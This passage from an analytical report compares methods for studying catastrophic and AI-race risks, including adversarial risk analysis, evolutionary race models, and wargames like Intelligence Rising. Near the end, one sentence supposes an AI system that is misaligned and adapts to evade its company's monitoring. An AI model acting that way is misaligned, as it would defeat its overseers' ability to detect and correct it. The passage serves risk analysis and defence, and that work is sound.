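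Rivalry could undermine the part of this argument that relies on a planner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that growing wealth may not lead to enough spending on safety if actors fail to coordinate. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, for instance, AI firms can race towards an AGI even though they all expect to lose from it. Single-planner models are useful for deciding what an international agreement should aim for, but an analyst needs a game-theoretic model to judge whether the parties would keep it.

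### Forecasting an opponent by modelling its decision

The two solutions to the race decision relied on forecasts that the rival has a 30 per cent chance of holding back if it sees nothing and a 60 per cent chance if it sees the state hold back first. Adversarial risk analysis is a way of estimating such probabilities. The analyst advises one side, treats the opponent's choice as uncertain, and estimates the probability of each option by solving the opponent's decision under many different guesses about the opponent's aims and beliefs.

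Suppose that the rival has the same payoffs as the state, and that the analyst is unsure only how dangerous the rival thinks the technology is. If the rival sees the state hold back, it will hold back too if it puts the risk above 10 per cent. If it cannot see what the state does, and thinks the state has a 30 per cent chance of holding back, it will hold back only if it puts the risk above 23 per cent. An analyst who thinks the rival's estimate has a 60 per cent chance of being above 10 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance of being above 23 per cent, will therefore forecast a 60 per cent chance that the rival holds back in the first case and a 30 per cent chance in the second. Intelligence about how foreign leaders view the dangers of AI would change both forecasts.

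Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, apply the method to undercover marshals on American flights. Terrorists do not know whether there are marshals on board. A hijacking has an 80 per cent chance of success without them and a 10 per cent chance with them. The government isn't sure which of two kinds of terrorist it faces, or what either wants. For each kind, a computer draws 10,000 sets of possible aims and beliefs and counts how often a hijacking would be the terrorist's best choice. It is the best choice in 84 per cent of draws for the kind that the government thinks four times as likely, and in 39 per cent for the other, which gives an overall probability of 75 per cent. On the government's scale of payoffs, using marshals then scores 74.0 and not using them scores 45.9.

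The government could have reached this decision with much less work. If its other figures stay the same, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above 31 per cent, and it is above that for both kinds of terrorist. The simulation would matter more if marshals were more expensive or if terrorists could see the defences.

#### Where to stop guessing

A government trying to predict a terrorist who is trying to predict it faces an endless regress, because each side's prediction depends on the other's. Rios and Rios Insua model further levels of this reasoning until the government has no more information to use. They then use a probability distribution that represents ignorance and check whether the recommendation depends on it. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, cite evidence that people rarely think more than two levels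 deep, except in highly structured games such as chess.

Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty. An analyst may not know what will happen once both sides have chosen, what the opponent wants and believes, or how the opponent makes decisions. Standard game theory resolves the third by assuming that each side looks for an equilibrium. It also usually assumes that the sides know each other's aims and beliefs, or at least agree on how likely the possibilities are. This second assumption is hard to accept when one side is hiding its intentions. Conventional risk analysis avoids it but, according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), cannot represent an intelligent opponent's strategic thinking. Adversarial risk analysis is meant to overcome both problems.

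One drawback of this method is that the analyst has to assign probabilities to an opponent's aims, beliefs and way of thinking, usually without a record of similar decisions to check them against. Another is that it can be used to advise only one side. Diplomats drafting a treaty need to know whether every party would keep it if the others did, so they have to look for an equilibrium.

### Evolutionary models of AI races

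Companies may copy practices that seem to work for others instead of calculating a best response. Evolutionary game theory models this as a population in which more successful strategies spread by imitation and developers occasionally switch strategies at random. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses it to model an AI race among 100 developers who compete in pairs. A developer can always take precautions, never take them, or begin with precautions and then copy its opponent's last move. A developer that skips precautions works *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of losing everything it has earned.

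When the prize for winning is much larger than the income along the way, developers are better off all taking precautions if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but precautions spread through the population only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). Above the first threshold, the extra speed no longer makes up for the chance of losing the prize. The second is higher because a careful developer shares the prize with another careful one but gets nothing against a careless one.

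If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, carelessness spreads although everyone would gain from care, so regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, developers take precautions without being made to. Below 33 per cent, compulsory precautions make them worse off. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) likewise reports that unconditional penalties for unsafe development can reduce welfare in a short race. Han and colleagues find that developers may be more careful than is good for them when the race is long enough for income along the way to matter more than the prize.

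Applying these boundaries to existential risk would be a mistake, because the most a developer can lose in the model is its winnings. That is why a 30 per cent chance of disaster can be worth taking. Han and colleagues get similar results when the developers in a race share the setback, but extinction would also kill everyone who wasn't in the race.

Evolutionary models are more useful for studying how a practice spreads through an industry. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) suggests that when firms or nations are very unequal, regulators may be able to change how all of them behave by intervening with a minority. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cautions that most existing models assume winner-takes-all races, although AI laboratories could also share safety tests or agree to spread extraordinary profits more widely.

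Players can behave very differently from what these models predict. For the two-player race that Pham and colleagues gave to language models, an evolutionary model at its main setting predicts that players will choose Unsafe 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. People's choices did not differ significantly between these two risk levels. One language model never chose Unsafe at any level of risk when the instructions described a technology race, but chose it up to a third of the time when the instructions described a different scenario with the same rules.

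Pham and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation, because the evolutionary model describes which strategies survive in a population, while the experiment records individual choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that a small evolutionary model does reproduce the pattern of its human participants' choices, so whether such a model matches human behaviour may depend heavily on its settings.

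### What wargames add

In a wargame, people take the roles of decision-makers and work through an imagined crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of one scenario from RAND's Day After AGI exercises. Participants advised the US president in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and asked the government for support.

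The participants disagreed about much the same things that determine the payoffs in a race model. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. They all had to judge technical claims they couldn't verify, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

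The scenario fixes China's programme in advance, so the exercise is closer to a decision with a fixed forecast than to a full game. It shows how American advisers might disagree, but provides little evidence about how China would respond to their advice.

In *Intelligence Rising*, a game developed by researchers in Britain and the United States, players usually form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

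Companies in these games often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it in their own work. Some players signed treaties against further research and then continued it in secret. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events, and a team could find near the end that a rival had stolen its lead. Often more than one team developed the most advanced AI on the final turn, so several systems had to be safe. States that were about to lose a race sometimes attacked to stop the winner from using its AI. Hurried negotiations at the end usually failed. The games went better when teams built trust early, agreed on inspections and paused before building the most advanced systems, or when states promised to respect each other's independence after one of them had won.

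A model with only two choices, race and restrain, leaves out nearly all of this. Wargames can therefore help an analyst decide which actions and responses to include. For example, if players repeatedly cheat on treaties in secret, the analyst can add that option to the model and see whether the recommendation changes.

#### Why wargames do not yield probabilities

How often an outcome occurs in a game such as *Intelligence Rising* depends on the rules, the facilitators and the players, so the frequency is not a forecast. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, but this doesn't mean that the real chance is one in three.

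The game's designers made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and made companies outpace governments that did not act early. Facilitators used their own judgement to decide what many actions achieved. Dice usually determined whether the final AI was safe, even when every team had kept to an agreement, so the number of catastrophes partly reflects the odds the designers chose. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and reported the results. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

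The players also differed from typical decision-makers. Most groups had heard of the game by word of mouth and were already interested in AI risk. Most players, including those who played Chinese leaders, were European or American. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players often portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, which may reflect the players more than China.

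Even unbiased games would be a poor way to measure small risks. An outcome with a 5 per cent chance in each game would not occur in any of 43 independent games about one time in nine, or in any of six games about three times in four.

### Matching methods to risks

Different decisions about the same risk can call for different methods, so the following table sorts decisions as well as risks.

| Risk and decision | Example | Suitable method |
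|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't react to precautions | deflecting an asteroid, preventing a leak from a laboratory | probabilistic risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis |
| Others add to the risk, but their choices don't change what is best | a prevention programme that is worth its full cost to one country | ordinary decision analysis with a fixed forecast |
| Society must weigh benefits against danger | how much risk to accept for faster growth | single-planner model |
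| One side must prepare for an opponent that adapts | defence against an engineered pandemic | adversarial risk analysis |
| A few rivals respond to one another | a nuclear crisis, an AI race, a treaty to limit either | game with each side's payoffs, solved for a range of probabilities |
| Many countries must contribute to a common target | avoiding a climate threshold | public-goods game, with experiments |
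| Many developers copy one another's practices | safety standards in a growing industry | evolutionary model |
| Nobody is sure what the actors could do | the weeks after a company claims to have AGI | wargame, followed by one of the other methods |

An AI company could use several of these methods in the same week. It can use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often its monitoring software fails, but may need a game-theoretic model to decide whether to announce a pause. If the company suspects that its own AI system is misaligned and would adapt to the monitoring, it should also treat the system as an opponent when analyzing the monitoring.

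### Limits common to the games

Most of the games treat a state as a single actor with one set of aims. In *Intelligence Rising*, American elections sometimes ended a policy that other states had relied on, and companies pursued aims of their own. Suppose that a rival government has an 80 per cent chance of wanting restraint and, if it does, a 75 per cent chance of being able to impose it on its companies. The overall chance of restraint is then 60 per cent. Better diplomacy alone can raise this to at most 75 per cent, because the government might still fail to control its companies.

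Analysts usually invent the payoffs, and modest changes to them can reverse the advice. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, restraint was worth −8.5 and racing −13.9 when the rival responded to restraint. If disaster were worth −40 instead of −90, restraint would be worth −4.5 and racing −3.9, so racing would be the better choice. Real data about the value of life would narrow the range of payoffs for ordinary citizens, but wouldn't show how much a particular leader values victory.

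A game can also have several equilibria, as the Stag Hunt does, and game theory often gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Banks and colleagues point out that opponents may act on different equilibria. With the original payoffs and a 20 per cent risk, one state would then hold back alone and receive a payoff of −21.2, even though each state had chosen a best response to what it expected the other to do. Communication, past behaviour and trust may determine which equilibrium occurs, but most of the simple models leave them out.

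For many of the most serious risks, nobody knows the probability of catastrophe. Analysts can report the values at which their advice changes, such as the 11 and 23 per cent in the worked example, instead of choosing one estimate and hiding their uncertainty. But two officials who put the risk at 5 and 50 per cent would still get opposite advice from that example, and modelling the rival in more detail would not show whose estimate of the technology's risk was right.
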